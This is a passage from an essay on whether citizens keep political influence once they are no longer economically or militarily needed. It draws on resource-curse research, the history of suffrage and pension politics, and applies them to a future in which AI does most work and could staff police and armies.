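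Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and other differences, he estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Governments that relied more on personal and business taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so oil may mostly affect democracy in other ways. Oil money also pays for public jobs, subsidies and soldiers, which can keep citizens quiet whether or not the state needs those citizens economically.

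Exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. This fits the idea that governments listen to the people they need, since farming employs many people and its revenue is harder for the state to collect. But the finding doesn't show whether employment or revenue matters more.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment that isolated the effect of where a government's revenue comes from. The 1,863 Indonesian villagers in the experiment monitored officials more closely after a "taxation" treatment but not after a "windfall" treatment. People may therefore watch a government less carefully when it isn't spending their money, even if they have the same rights.

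### The dispute over the oil evidence

Kuwait and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and statistical controls can't capture every difference. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Ross had already noted in his 2001 article that the effect of oil lost statistical significance when he made a similar adjustment.

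Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and foreign companies took most of the profits in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

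This reply helps the argument about need, because the oil was there before 1980 too, but the money went to different recipients. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, reach a similar conclusion with better revenue data. They find that the effect comes mainly from the mix of taxes and other income and builds up over the long term.

But democracy was also spreading through Latin America and eastern Europe after 1980, while largely bypassing the Gulf monarchies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is mostly confined to those monarchies. They also see survivorship bias in the comparison, because a small emirate without oil might have become a province of its neighbour and never appeared in the data. When they correct for this, they find no curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

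*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that of 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least a decade, 33 were more democratic ten years after the peak. That count exaggerates the effect, because democracy was spreading in many places anyway. Relative to the trend among these producers, their democracy scores rose by about 9 points out of 100 in 15 years. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy grew, as the theory predicts. However, countries whose production peaked after 1980 mostly just stopped falling further behind countries without oil.

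There is fairly good evidence that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Schmoll and Swenson accept this in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, although they see no consensus on whether a general resource curse exists. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is much weaker, and some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes them more stable. If income from AI had the same political effects as oil, it would be more likely to stop people from gaining rights than to take away rights they already have.

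### Norway and Kuwait

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found oil in its part of the North Sea. The government saves much of its oil income in a fund, parliament controls what it spends, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that promote democracy. This suggests that Norway's early democratic institutions mattered, although Norway was also rich and had peaceful neighbours.

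Kuwait's oil money arrived before such institutions were secure. The ruler had depended on merchants for revenue, and in 1938 they pressed him into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946 and freed his successors from that dependence. Kuwait later had one of the strongest parliaments in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

Kuwaiti citizens have long received free healthcare and secure public jobs, which shows that a state can be generous to people whose taxes it doesn't need. But their position is less secure than this generosity suggests. A 2026 decree took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026). In October, the state revoked the citizenship of 415 people, including a billionaire, as part of a review of citizenship files (The National, *Kuwait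 revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026).

Kuwait also suggests that being economically needed is not enough to give people political influence. Only about 1.5 million of its 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote. The country could not function without them, but each worker is easy to replace from abroad and can lose the right to stay.

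Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, but its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still relies on people to staff its offices and army. Its example therefore doesn't show that democracy could survive if the government didn't need its citizens at all.

### Votes won by the threat of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. In their view, paying the poor to stay calm would not have been enough, because the rich could stop paying once the danger had passed, whereas votes are harder to take back.

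Suppose a revolution would leave each poor household €2,000 a year better off, and the rich can afford to pay each one €5,000 in any year when a revolution is possible:

| Revolution is possible in | Average payment per year | What the poor do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year out of 5 | €1,000 | Revolt, unless they get something more lasting, such as the vote |
| 4 years out of 5 | €4,000 | Accept the payments and stay without the vote |

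People who are only occasionally dangerous may gain more lasting rights than people who always are. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, whose workers were well organised, introduced state pensions and health insurance decades before it had a government answerable to parliament.

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether fear of revolution contributes to democratic reform. In 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Constituencies with more of these riots within ten kilometres then elected more supporters of parliamentary reform, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832.

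The labourers influenced politics while machines were making them less useful, which counts against the idea that influence comes only from productive work. But they gained little themselves. Courts had 19 of them hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The 1832 act mainly helped middle-class men, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

Wider suffrage has other explanations. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many in the British elite wanted reform because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours for a few and more on things like clean water. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski compared reforms around the world and concluded that poorer men mostly had to fight for the vote, while parties extended it to women when they hoped to win women's support. Women in New Zealand got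 the vote in 1893 without a war or a threat of revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that votes are a better promise than payments only because they are difficult to take away. If a government could cancel elections without risking a revolt, people's existing right to vote would be no safer than the payments were.

### Votes won by military service

John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that rulers shared power when they needed poor men to fight, and had less reason to do so when they could hire mercenaries. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote" after the country introduced general conscription in 1901, and most men got the vote in 1909. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, and to servicemen from 19, but took it away from conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting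 age to 18 during the Vietnam War, when men could be drafted at 18.

The pattern has large exceptions. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but until 1918 weighted votes by how much tax people paid. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without holding free elections. Britain's 1918 law extending the vote left out women under 30, although many young women had worked in its munitions factories. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars, expected its men to do military service and did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. The link between military service and the vote could explain the Swiss case, but so could ordinary prejudice.

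The period after the need for soldiers declined is more relevant to AI. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and finds that railways made huge armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and many European countries followed, but none of them took the vote away from men who no longer had to fight. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has remained a democracy.

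This is probably the best historical evidence that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. But these countries had lost only one reason to listen to their citizens. They still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers, and their remaining armies were made up of people.

### Pensioners

Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet politicians compete to please them. Since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. This would be hard to explain if political influence required economic usefulness.

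Votes can't be the whole explanation for pension spending, even though pensioners vote in large numbers. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) and found that, after allowing for income and the age of the population, democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions than other countries.

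Much of pensioners' political support comes from people who work. Adult children would have to look after their parents if the state didn't, and many people think pensioners have earned their money through past work. Nearly every worker also expects to become a pensioner, so workers who vote for generous pensions are partly voting for their own future income.

British pensioners abroad give some idea of what happens when part of this support is missing. Britain has long refused to increase the state pensions of more than 400,000 people who retired to countries such as Canada and Australia. They paid the same contributions as other pensioners, but they are scattered, and until 2024 they lost their vote after 15 years away. Britain does raise pensions for those in the United States and the European Union, where international agreements cover them. Law can therefore protect people who have neither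 work nor votes, but in this case another government backed the law.

If AI did nearly all the work, almost everyone would be in a pensioner's position. They would have far more voting power than today's pensioners, because they would be nearly the whole electorate and no large group of workers would resent paying for them. But they would lack the support of a working majority that expects to retire one day, and few could say they had earned their income by working. The money would come from the owners of machines, who might never expect to need a pension. The success of today's pensioners is therefore good evidence that people can keep influence while others work, but weak evidence that they would keep it if almost nobody worked.

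### When machines also enforce the rules

Every government in this history needed people to carry out its orders. In February 1917 the tsar's soldiers in Petrograd were ordered to fire on crowds, and within days many had changed sides. In January 2005 Russian pensioners blocked roads after losing free transport, and the government responded by raising pensions earlier than planned. The pensioners had no work to withhold, but to clear the roads by force the government would have needed police officers to drag old people away.

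A government with automated police, offices and soldiers wouldn't depend on people being willing to carry out its orders, an advantage no oil state has had. Automation would also weaken the institutions that protected Norway. A court can rule that an order is illegal, but the ruling has no effect unless it is obeyed. Whether an automated police force obeyed it would depend on how the system was built and who could alter it. Losing economic importance may therefore be more dangerous with AI than past cases suggest.

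In other ways the comparison with oil may be too pessimistic. Much of the income from AI would go to old, rich democracies, where the evidence for a resource curse is weakest. It would also go to private companies first, and oil did little visible harm to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits. But if AI companies kept most of the profits, people might have to worry more about the companies' power than the state's.

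Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare governments that would live on AI revenue to rentier states. They want countries to pass token taxes before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. Acting early makes sense if institutions last better when they are in place before the money arrives. But a few good years afterwards would be weak evidence that the institutions will last, because the effect of oil revenue builds up slowly. The same caution applies to *Ballots over Barrels*, in which Swenson and Schmoll find that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics as rentier state theory predicts.

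### Whether supervisors and bodies would count as needed

People who supervise AI agents or act as their bodies would still work, but the state might not depend on them much. Suppose a country's income triples while wages fall from 60% of it to 10%, and the government takes 30% of wages and 20% of income from capital. Wage taxes then fall from 69% of its revenue to 14%, even if every adult still has a job. Citizens who refused to pay these taxes would threaten the budget much less than before.

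People's work could give them more political influence than their taxes do. If no robot could repair power lines, the people who repair them could stop the economy by going on strike. But Kuwait's economy also depends on foreign workers, and they have little political influence. A mechanic with a vote and a secure right to stay is in a much better position, because the government can't respond to a strike by deporting her. If AI instructions let almost anyone do her job, though, she would become as easy to replace as many of those workers.

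Supervisors of automated police and armies would be needed most of all. If a few hundred people had to approve each use of force, they could refuse, as the soldiers in Petrograd did. But a ruler could choose, pay and watch a few hundred people much more easily than a large army, so the supervisors' power to refuse would protect everyone else only if the law made them hard to replace.

### What would favour each side

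Some useful evidence could arrive before AI does most work:

| Development to watch | Influence depends on need if | Institutions can replace need if |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes shrink as a share of a democracy's revenue | Public services get worse even when voters clearly want them to improve | Spending keeps following what voters want |
| Large occupations lose their jobs to AI | They lose benefits faster than employed groups with as many votes | They do as well as those groups |
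| Oil revenue falls for good | Autocracies start taxing people and then give them more say | They tax people and give them no more say |
| Police and armies automate | Governments ban or break up more protests | Courts still stop them, and the machines obey the courts |

The comparisons would need to include similar countries that had changed less, because recessions, wars and new governments also affect spending and protests. Voting rights would change too slowly to be the only measure, so researchers should also record how often a vote, a court ruling or a protest changes what a government does.

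Automated police and armies would be the most informative test of whether political influence depends on being needed, since every past government has needed people to enforce its orders. This would also be the most dangerous test to wait for, because if influence does depend on need, citizens might learn this only after they had lost the means to reverse the change.
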